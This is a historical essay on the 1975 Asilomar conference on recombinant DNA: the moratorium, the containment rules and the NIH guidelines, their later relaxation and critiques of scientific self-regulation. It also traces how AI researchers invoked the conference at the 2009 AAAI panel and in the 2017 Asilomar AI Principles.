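# The 1975 Asilomar recombinant DNA conference as a template for AI governance

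## What happened at Asilomar in 1975

In February 1975, molecular biologists from more than a dozen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide how to end a voluntary pause on certain gene-splicing experiments and what safeguards to adopt when resuming them. People who worry about artificial intelligence often cite the meeting because the scientists restrained their own technology before it had hurt anyone and before any law required them to. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined the meeting for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, to judge whether early preparations for AI have a realistic chance of success.

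### The technique and the worry

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The usual method starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that many bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome and that copies itself independently. A biologist extracts the plasmid, cuts it open with a restriction enzyme (which cuts DNA at particular points), cuts DNA from another species in the same way, and mixes the two. Some loops close again with a foreign piece inside. The biologist then puts these loops into a bacterium, and whenever the bacterium divides, each daughter cell inherits a copy. Biologists call the plasmid the vector and the bacterium the host; a virus can also serve as a vector. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* put the foreign share at less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's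 DNA.

Much of the worry came from the choice of *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) as the usual host. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The laboratory strain, K-12, does not normally settle in a healthy gut. But Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that it stays alive as it passes through, so it might transfer a plasmid to a hardier bacterium.

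The other ingredient was simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In the 1950s, millions of people received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. By the early 1970s, researchers had not found any illness that it caused in them, but they had not looked very hard.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether the virus SV40 could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. In spring 1971 his group began preparing to splice SV40 to a bacterial gene, using material from lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. The plan might also let bacteria multiply SV40 DNA, which interested Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group. She described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. SV40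 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and Pollack did not want its genes inside a bacterium that grows in the human gut.

Berg consulted colleagues and in the autumn postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. The dates come from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a detailed history by Fredrickson, who had issued the federal rules. Grace gets the order slightly wrong, saying that Pollack objected only after Berg's group had built the hybrid in 1972.

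Berg also asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 biomedical scientists, almost all American, came to Asilomar for it in January 1973. They reviewed the known viruses and found no evidence that any had caused a human cancer. The proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA, but they include a sharp exchange about acceptable risk. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments.

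Meanwhile, the technique was becoming easy. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had isolated a restriction enzyme, EcoRI, that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it can join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." On the last morning, after about half an hour's discussion, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on the hazards. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter, and *Science* published it that September.

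The Academy gave the job to Berg. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids, and some planned the same tumour-virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. He gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

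### The 1974 letter

They did so in July, over eleven signatures, Watson's, Boyer's and Cohen's among them. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 was the construction of new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin production which their strain did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
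- Type 2 was the linking of DNA from tumour viruses, or from any other animal virus, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. Berg's abandoned experiment belonged here.

The committee was less strict about animal DNA and left researchers free to join it to a plasmid or a bacteriophage. It said such plans should be "carefully weighed", because many animal cells contain sequences in common with a class of tumour viruses.

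Later accounts describe the scope of the 1974 moratorium inconsistently. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general, Grace counts three types of delayed experiment, and Time narrows the viral category to tumour viruses. The moratorium covered much less than the whole field, but its viral category was somewhat broader than tumour viruses alone.

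The signatories conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile research would be delayed or never done. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause had no legal force, but researchers everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine.

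### Four days in February

Attendance figures for the 1975 conference differ because the sources count different numbers of journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants, including 21 from the news media. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives 150, 16 of them journalists. Without the journalists, both counts come to 134, including a few lawyers as well as the scientists.

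David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting on Monday 24 February by warning that if the people in the room could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Technical talks filled most of the first day. The quarrels began on Tuesday, when a working group on plasmids and bacteriophages presented a long scheme for classifying experiments by hazard. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that its recommendations would become legislation. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked panel members who had handled organisms that cause epidemics to raise their hands, and the panel admitted it was short of such experience. Then Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without imposing the report's categorical restrictions. Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months.

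That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on biological containment, an idea that did much to break the deadlock. Until then the discussion had been about physical containment, meaning equipment and procedures that keep organisms from escaping the laboratory. Brenner pressed for experimenters to also use hosts and vectors so weakened that they should not survive outside it. A group of lambda specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer bacteriophage on paper by morning.

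The working group on animal viruses shows how far opinion moved. All its members but one first recommended that most experiments go ahead under existing National Cancer Institute rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, wrote a minority report arguing that experiments with animal-virus DNA should also wait for safer vectors. A day later the group unanimously endorsed both physical and biological containment in a revised report, and the organisers' final rule for animal viruses was close to what Lewis had wanted.

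On Wednesday night, after an evening session with lawyers, the organisers wrote a provisional statement. Participants had copies at 8:30 on Thursday, with a noon deadline. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph. Berg said he would prefer a more informal way of reaching consensus, as a series of ballots would have taken up the morning. But Brenner proposed testing the room's reaction to one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Participants raised their hands, and Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. He could not avoid further votes after that, and the participants debated the sections and voted by show of hands on amended propositions. One protested that the careful work of his panel had "been prostituted".

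As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen objected loudly that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it. Fredrickson identifies Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute both told him later that they had opposed it too. The opponents probably had different complaints, since Cohen objected to the procedure and Watson to the restrictions themselves. Szybalski later sat on the NIH committee that wrote the permanent rules.

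Cohen had a point about the wording. Participants overwhelmingly supported resuming most work behind physical and biological barriers, but they left the final text to the five organisers, who redrafted it to reflect the votes and written comments that arrived after the meeting. The organisers dropped section 5 because the meeting had never discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions. In its place, they attached to their own report a model of how institutions might monitor compliance. The Academy's reviewers approved the result on 20 May, and it appeared in June as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. A surviving draft of the *Summary Statement* opens in a more personal tone, with the achievements "we have heard about".

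### Matching experiments to containment

The organisers based the summary statement on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, with stricter standards at the beginning and adjustments as knowledge improved. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They set out four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

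| Level | Laboratory | Host and vector | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | No special requirement | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing vectors allowed until safer ones arrive | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
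| Moderate | Transfers in safety cabinets; gloves; air pressure below that outside | Clearly impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals, put into bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory | Extending antibiotic resistance in the more virulent of the permitted pathogens |

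Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. Scientists could now go ahead with much of the work the 1974 committee had asked them to defer, including work with animal viruses, as long as they used the right laboratory and a weakened host.

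The summary statement was not binding, but the NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference ended and adopted the provisional version as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The committee's own guidelines took sixteen months. One subcommittee wrote a draft, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole in July 1975. Most of the critics who wrote in called the result too lax, so a second subcommittee wrote another draft. In December the committee compared the three versions and voted item by item. After a public meeting in February 1976, Fredrickson, by then director of the NIH, issued the guidelines on 23 June.

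The NIH kept four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, roughly equivalent to the four in the table. It graded *E. coli* hosts separately. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with a suitable plasmid or bacteriophage. EK2 meant a genetically weakened combination that had passed laboratory tests. EK3 meant an EK2 combination that had also proved weak in animal tests.

Berg's old plan to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli* shows how containment requirements were set. The National Cancer Institute classed SV40 itself as a low-risk tumour virus, which researchers could handle under conditions equivalent to P2. Putting its DNA inside a gut bacterium raised the estimated risk. In 1975 the organisers rated the combination as moderate risk, about P3, and required a weakened host. In 1976 the NIH set a stricter requirement of either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 host for approval by January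 1977, so researchers could not yet use the P3 option. They needed one of the few P4 laboratories, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. If they then cloned the viral DNA and showed that it carried no harmful regions, they could move the work to P3 with EK2.

In an EK2 host, a marker gene on the vector could survive outside specially designed laboratory conditions at a frequency of no more than one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. The NIH kept this limit in its later *Appendix I. Biological Containment*. Biologists could meet it by making the bacterium sensitive to bile, for example, or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Singer describes the sort of accident the NIH had in mind, in which a worker swallows a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. For a thousand bacteria at the limit, the expected number of survivors is 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁵, or one for every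 100,000 such accidents. Because the limit is a rate, a big enough spill could still leave survivors, which is a good reason to cap volumes as well. The NIH kept the ten-litre ceiling for recombinants known to make harmful products, though its committee could grant exceptions.

The NIH's list of forbidden experiments was longer than the one from 1975. The additions included releasing recombinant organisms into the environment, making plant diseases more virulent, and giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally if that could compromise treatment. The NIH's ban on toxin genes was narrower, covering only those for very potent toxins such as botulinus toxin.

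### The rules relax

The restrictions stayed at roughly this level for two and a half years, until they were undone mostly by evidence about K-12. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid working group had made similar calculations in its 1975 report, but the debate at Asilomar had moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

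In December 1978 the NIH generally lowered the containment required for experiments and exempted the least worrying classes from its guidelines. It also created a procedure for anyone to propose changes, and revisions followed about every three months. In January 1980 it reduced physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Talbot reported in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard after a decade of experiments in thousands of laboratories. The guidelines still exist, and the version in force in January 2026 exempts cloning DNA in K-12 unless the DNA comes from a pathogen in Risk Group 3 or 4, the two most dangerous classes, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

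## Why researchers complied and what the conference achieved

The 1974 moratorium had no legal force and many biologists disliked it, yet Grace concluded that everyone observed it for the seven months until the 1975 conference. France was a partial exception to the voluntary approach. Fredrickson mentions in a footnote that a state research agency there imposed similar limits through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. An institution that broke the 1976 NIH guidelines could lose its NIH funds, so compliance with the moratorium is harder to explain than compliance with the guidelines. It also matters more to anyone who hopes to repeat the moratorium.

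### Restraint without enforcement

The field was small. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so it was possible to keep things more or less under control. The people asking for restraint were also among the field's most eminent members. Three of the five organisers of the 1975 conference won Nobel prizes, including Baltimore, who won his later that year.

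The signatories also included people who might have resisted. According to an account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the planning meeting in April 1974 and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign the committee's letter instead, and later added Boyer. By signing, Cohen and Boyer, whose method had made the work easy, publicly committed to deferring part of it.

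The field was small enough that researchers knew one another's plans and could object to them. Pollack's telephone call annoyed Berg, who argued back before he gave way. Mertz gave up a thesis project that had looked good. She later said she had thought of the atomic bomb and did not want to be responsible for such a danger, however tiny the chance.

The 1975 conference intensified this pressure. The law professor Roger Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, compared it to a town meeting in colonial New England, where neighbours lived in constant view of one another and badly wanted to agree. Participants had assigned roommates, ate together at fixed hours and had little reason to leave the grounds. Cohen complained afterwards that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics in the room, told Fredrickson that he had voted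 for the final statement because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The participants probably agreed less than the lopsided vote suggested.

Social pressure had also failed in the same community not long before. Lewis, the NIH virologist, worked with hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus and wanted laboratories that received samples to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions. The NIH adopted his idea, but some researchers who signed the resulting agreement did not honour it.

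The committee asked for less in the moratorium, and Baltimore later said it had chosen its requests partly for their chances of acceptance. The case against the two types of experiment it wanted deferred seemed obvious enough for people to accept without much thought. The arguments about joining animal DNA to plasmids were vaguer, and the committee feared that taking a strong position on them would make the whole statement harder to accept. Compliance was therefore universal partly because the committee limited what it asked for. The wait was still a burden. Watson remembered being depressed because he could not see when his experiments would start, and he put the eventual delay, including the time spent on the new rules, at a couple of years.

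### Fear of outside control

Scientists also expected that others would write the rules if they did not. Dworkin recalled that for three days the chairs ignored policy questions from the floor or ruled them out of order, while speakers repeatedly said that avoiding outside control was crucial. Brenner warned that doing nothing would look self-serving and bring in the government. Singer was still writing in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", which she thought would be inflexible.

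Dworkin made the threat more personal. He had heard about the conference, asked Berg for a chance to speak, and got twenty minutes on the last night. He explained that if recombinant DNA injured anyone, researchers and their institutions might have to pay, either for negligence or under strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. He also discussed workers' compensation and federal workplace safety law, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over laboratory rules. All this would have been elementary to lawyers, but the scientists found it, in his words, "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them.

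Several organisers told Dworkin the next morning that the legal session had greatly influenced their provisional statement. Berg later called the session the turning point of the meeting. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, was troubled that his colleagues seemed more worried about lawsuits than about giving somebody cancer.

The talk cannot explain the moratorium, which had begun seven months earlier, and Brenner's session on weakened hosts had started to break the deadlock the day before. Dworkin also complained in his article that the organisers had scheduled the lawyers too late to have much impact. His claims can both be true if the talk did more to convince people that they needed rules by noon on Thursday than to settle what the rules should be.

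### Witnesses and a narrow agenda

Journalists at the conference could question speakers and join the evening discussions, as long as they published nothing until it was over. Brenner remembered that Watergate had left everybody worried about seeming to hide something. When participants voted on whether reporters should ever have to switch off their tape recorders, only he was in favour. Berg believed the press kept the conference from looking like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to live with. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats taking responsibility at the conference as a speech act that scientists performed in front of witnesses. This is better evidence of how the conference gained acceptance than of why laboratories complied, though a scientist would have risked more embarrassment by breaking such a public commitment than a private one.

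Finally, the organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the conference would not discuss genetically engineering humans or using gene splicing in weapons. He thought human genetic engineering was so bound up with values and political motives that it would obscure the technical questions. The organisers also mixed discussion of hazards with ordinary research talks, because Berg expected scientists to get bored if they discussed only risk. This seems to have worked, as Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, watched participants queue for a payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about advances they had just heard of.

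### What funding added

After 1976, compliance depended much less on goodwill. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH then supplied more than 90 per cent of the money for research, and that two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead. The guidelines were not regulations. The NIH relied on contract law, and at first required institutions to sign a memorandum promising to obey the guidelines. Anyone who did not need the money was free to ignore them, although companies generally followed them too.

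### Grace's verdict

In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos, who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, says some people remember the 1975 conference as a model of self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist gathering that shut people out. Grace's study is useful because it separates three questions that are mixed together in these memories: whether the danger was real, whether the measures worked as intended, and whether they would have helped if the danger had been real.

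When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the study, it said that Grace had read primary and secondary sources and conducted four interviews. Three were with the biologists Berg, Baltimore and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not at the conference. The fourth was with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about early responses to future risks. MIRI noted that nobody had independently vetted the conclusions. Berg and Baltimore had organised the conference, so their opinions on why it succeeded deserve somewhat less weight.

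The conference met its immediate goals well, as the main steps from the moratorium to the loosening of the rules went much as their planners had hoped. Grace found that the hazards themselves were close to non-existent. The scientists were not foolish to be cautious, since Berg says most of the committee privately expected little or no risk but could not call it zero. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known at the time that the hazards were so small.

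Laboratory safety improved regardless. Recombinant DNA research had attracted biochemists who had never worked with disease-causing organisms. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of bacterial culture down the drain, which horrified experienced microbiologists. The guidelines forced them to learn better habits, which were also useful against natural pathogens.

The weakened hosts did less well. The easiest way to make *E. coli* dependent on a nutrient was to remove a gene it needs to make that nutrient. Wild *E. coli* still have the gene and live in the same places. When Church and his colleagues broke open wild bacteria near disabled strains, the disabled strains survived on what spilled out. Church had a reason to look for the flaw, because he had developed a competing way of disabling bacteria, but his experiment is one of the few in this history that tested the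 containment directly.

Grace uses an example to show how much such imperfect precautions would have helped against a real danger. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and elaborate precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm by reducing outbreaks from twelve a year to six. If it destroys civilisation, only the first escape matters, and the precautions increase the average wait for it from one month to two.

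The odds are worse over longer periods. If escapes happen at random, the chance of a year without one rises from e⁻¹², or about 0.0006 per cent, to e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. For an even chance of ten years without an escape, the laboratory would have to make escapes about 170 times rarer. Precautions that are useful against ordinary accidents can therefore be nearly worthless when a single failure would be catastrophic.

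The absence of a disaster also cannot show whether the 1975 precautions were good enough. If the hazard was almost zero, an accident-free record was almost certain under any rules or none. Fredrickson insists that any judgement of the conference should leave out both the later absence of harm and the later benefits of the research. A count of how often harmless recombinant organisms escaped after 1975 would be better evidence, but Grace, who suggested one, did not attempt it.

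It is also uncertain whether the scientists would have stopped for longer if the work had looked more dangerous. They did forbid some experiments, and they could have moved others into stricter categories. But several participants noticed that people readily saw the risks in other laboratories' experiments and not in their own. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry because his own work did not need the technique. Some scientists opposed any limit on research as a matter of principle. Grace left the question open, and the evidence probably cannot settle it, because the scientists never had to give up a large part of their field.

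### Who defined the problem

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a social history of the controversy, thought the discussion was too narrow. As Grace quotes him, the participants assessed the hazards of experiments they particularly wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. He also criticised the guest list, which included few people from the health sciences and nobody representing environmental interests. The organisers could have asked professional bodies in infectious disease for nominations or issued an open call for papers on risk. Krimsky admitted that they might have lost control of the issues by doing so, and he thought they knew this.

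The exclusion of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the accidents the conference did discuss turned out to be the smaller problem. The working group on plasmids thought military use might be the greatest hazard and wanted an international treaty to prohibit it. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered such work. According to a Federation of American Scientists statement included in Grace's notes, Soviet laboratories had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons. Baltimore still thinks natural organisms make more promising weapons, and a conference of molecular biologists could hardly have stopped a secret state programme.

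In *Taking responsibility* (*Science*, 2025), Hurlbut criticizes self-regulation itself. He argues that the conference's legacy lies more in the idea that scientists earn public trust by governing themselves than in its rules. In his view, self-regulation can win the public's acquiescence and protect scientific autonomy for a while, but it eventually produces "reactive distrust". In the celebrated version of the story, scientists avoid both technological risk and the dangers of public reaction and overregulation, which makes the public one of the hazards.

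In 1975, nine scientists from the activist group Science for the People wrote an open letter to the conference. They denied that molecular biologists could wisely regulate the technology on their own, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Dworkin admired the organisers for calling attention to risks in their own work, but thought that scientists who regulate scientists invite comparison with foxes guarding a chicken coop and can never disprove the charge. He also noticed that nobody raised the idea of not doing the research at all.

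Berg and Baltimore reply that the conference could reach agreement because it kept to questions on which its members had some expertise. Later meetings on embryonic stem cells failed, Berg says, because people argued past one another about when life begins. He was content to leave other issues until they became imminent. He also argues that the public trusted scientists because the people with the most to gain from the research had themselves drawn attention to its dangers.

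The point about agreement convincingly explains how the conference succeeded, but it does not address Krimsky's objection to treating an agreement about part of the problem as a model for policy on all of it. The claim about trust was tested within eighteen months.

### Cambridge takes a vote

In 1976 Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The city council opened hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Mayor Al Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, according to Cambridge Day (2026). On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months, The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reported.

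The council also wanted a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, announced its members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He wrote that he had not appointed scientists because they were the ones in dispute, and he would struggle to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a structural engineer, a former mayor and a public health nurse. None did biological research, but one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, experience that Anderson had found badly lacking at Asilomar. The board could hire consultants, examine laboratory designs and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

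The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, like a jury. Its members then agreed unanimously that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed with the board's work.

Berg's side can point out that ordinary citizens, after months of study, largely endorsed rules that scientists had written, though Hurlbut's side can respond that the citizens first had to force their way into the process. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt. That is nearly the opposite of the effect Berg describes, but Vietnam, Watergate and the mayor's feelings about Harvard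 also did much to shape the mood. The board had finished guidelines to work from, so its success does not show that laypeople could have designed them.

Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the Cambridge council ratified the recommendations in February 1977. This made the containment rules law in the city, whereas Dworkin's main complaint about the 1975 conference was that it could not bind anyone. A city committee still oversees the rules.

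## How AI researchers have invoked the 1975 conference

People who work on AI have drawn at least three lessons from the 1975 conference: that scientists can pause their own work, that safeguards need not stop progress, and that experts should act before legislators do. These lessons support different policies. A pause fails if one capable laboratory carries on, but a safeguard can be worth having even if only some laboratories adopt it. A speaker in Michigan Public's anniversary report called Asilomar "this mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways, and its uses in AI fit that description. The first AI researchers to meet at Asilomar were fairly careful about which ideas they took from the 1975 conference.

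### The 2009 panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its 25 members divided into groups on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. After some months of emails and calls, they met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The group photograph in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* shows 19 people.

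In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote that they picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism. They shared the biologists' general aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the one from 1975. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced a sudden new ability and had a moratorium to resolve, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

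Berg's committee had raised an alarm about its own field, whereas in 2009 the alarm came from futurists and science fiction, and the panel mostly wanted to calm it. Its members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but they also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems would behave. They probably came closest to the spirit of 1974 when they recommended preparing for malicious software that learns about its victims, although they knew of no criminal who had used any.

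The panel's main legacy was a programme of study at Stanford, which Horvitz (2014) traced back to the 2009 panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. A standing committee would commission a report every five years for a century. The study's topics included both loss of control and the possibility that premature anxiety might slow or shut down valuable research. Horvitz expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in health care, to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

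Selman later drew the parallel more strongly in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides written about five years after the panel, which described the 2009 meeting as modelled on the 1975 one. By then many AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. That removed one of the contrasts with 1975, but Selman pointed out two others. He thought that the DNA experiments had posed immediate risks, and that physical measures, including a ban on certain experiments, had done a lot to deal with them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars need autonomy too.

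Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor a running system. This approach follows the second lesson but drops most of the first. It is also closer to Brenner's weakened bacteria than to a pause, since both add safety to the thing itself as well as to its containment. The biologists could at least count how many bacteria survived, whereas Selman listed the corresponding problem for AI, how to characterise new or unpredictable environments, as unsolved.

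### The 2017 conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic technological risks, held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of FLI's founders, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that the aim was to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working". He thought press coverage set people with different opinions against one another, so FLI barred journalists, whom the 1975 organisers had admitted, and forbade participants to reveal who had said what.

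The sequel took place at Asilomar in January 2017. A two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants was followed by a conference of two and a half days. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists 157 people, including one unidentified person in the group photograph. Tegmark's list adds two speakers, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati. Attendance was therefore about 160, far below the thousand or more that people sometimes report, and coincidentally very close to the 155 who attended in 1975.

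The guests came from many more fields than in 1975. They included economists, lawyers, philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Grace, whose study of the 1975 conference had come out eighteen months earlier, also attended. Several guests ran competing AI companies or later would, including Hassabis, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who was then also at OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic. FLI published recordings only of speakers who agreed.

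FLI did not explain its choice of site in the programme, its account of the drafting or its newsletter report on the meeting. Tegmark simply called it the sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. Two outside articles, Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, treat the venue as a deliberate, symbolic choice. This is an inference, but probably a correct one, because Horvitz and Selman, who had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism in 2009, sat on the 2017 organising committee with Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

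The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference produced the 23 voluntary Asilomar AI Principles. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they were drafted. The organisers compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports, looked for overlap and condensed it. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups edited the principles, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. A last survey measured support for each version. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

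This procedure was more orderly than the hurried vote of 1975. But such a high level of agreement is easier to reach with sentences that people can accept for different reasons. Under Principle 19, for instance, researchers should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld of the University of Washington and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville both signed the principles. Weld said that he agreed with Principle 19, but was bothered by what he took to be a hint that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Yampolskiy liked it because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible.

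Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, blamed the state of the field. He told Gizmodo that he and the other attendees were setting standards in a field with "no cohesive identity" (remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). The biologists of 1975 had been a much closer community.

### What each text asked of a laboratory

The 1975 organisers kept to laboratory safety, while the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers research funding, privacy, shared prosperity, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, mostly in one sentence each.

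Principle 22 comes closest to a rule about a dangerous kind of experiment. It applies to AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

| | 1975 summary statement | Principle 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Particular kinds of DNA in particular kinds of host | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves |
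| Safeguards | Four levels of containment, with details such as air pressure | "Strict safety and control measures", with no details |
| Forbidden work | Three kinds of experiment | None |
| Adoption | The NIH, as interim rules for federally supported laboratories | Signatures from individuals |

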